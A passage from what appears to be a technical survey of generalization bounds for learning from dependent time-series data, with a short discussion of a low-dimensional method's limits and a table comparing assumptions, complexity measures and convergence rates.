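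The method suits noiseless problems with few degrees of freedom. In ten dimensions, the distance to the nearest of $T$ points typically shrinks only like $T^{-1/10}$. In the Gaussian autoregression, the largest of 10,000 squared errors is about 15 even for the best predictor, whose risk is 1. Maurer can exclude a few outliers by using a union bound, which loosens the guarantee, but that does not help when every observation is noisy. The condition on $\phi$ also rules out both the Gaussian and the coin autoregression, because $\phi(l)=1$ at every lag for both.

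The table compares these bounds, with the corrections above and without logarithms in the rates, except in the last row.

| Assumption | Risk bounded | Complexity measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psi-weak dependence with exponential decay, bounded Lipschitz losses | Independent draw | Covering number | $T^{-\nu/(2\nu+2d)}$ if $\nu\ge4d$ |
| Contraction, bounded Lipschitz losses | Independent draw | Rademacher complexity of $T/M$ independent draws | $T^{-1/2}$ for a bounded linear class |
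| Exponential $\tau$-mixing, noise independent of inputs | Squared distance to the regression function | Covering number of the networks | $T^{-\nu/(\nu+d)}$ |
| Bounded losses, any process | Next observation given the past | Expected sequential covering number | $(\sum_tq_t^2)^{1/2}$ plus the discrepancy |
| Bounded losses, any process | Average over the path, each step given its past | Sequential Rademacher complexity | $T^{-1/2}$ for linear functions, no convergence for thresholds |
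| $\phi$-mixing, largest training loss near zero | Independent draw | Distance to the path | Distance term plus $M\log M/T$ |
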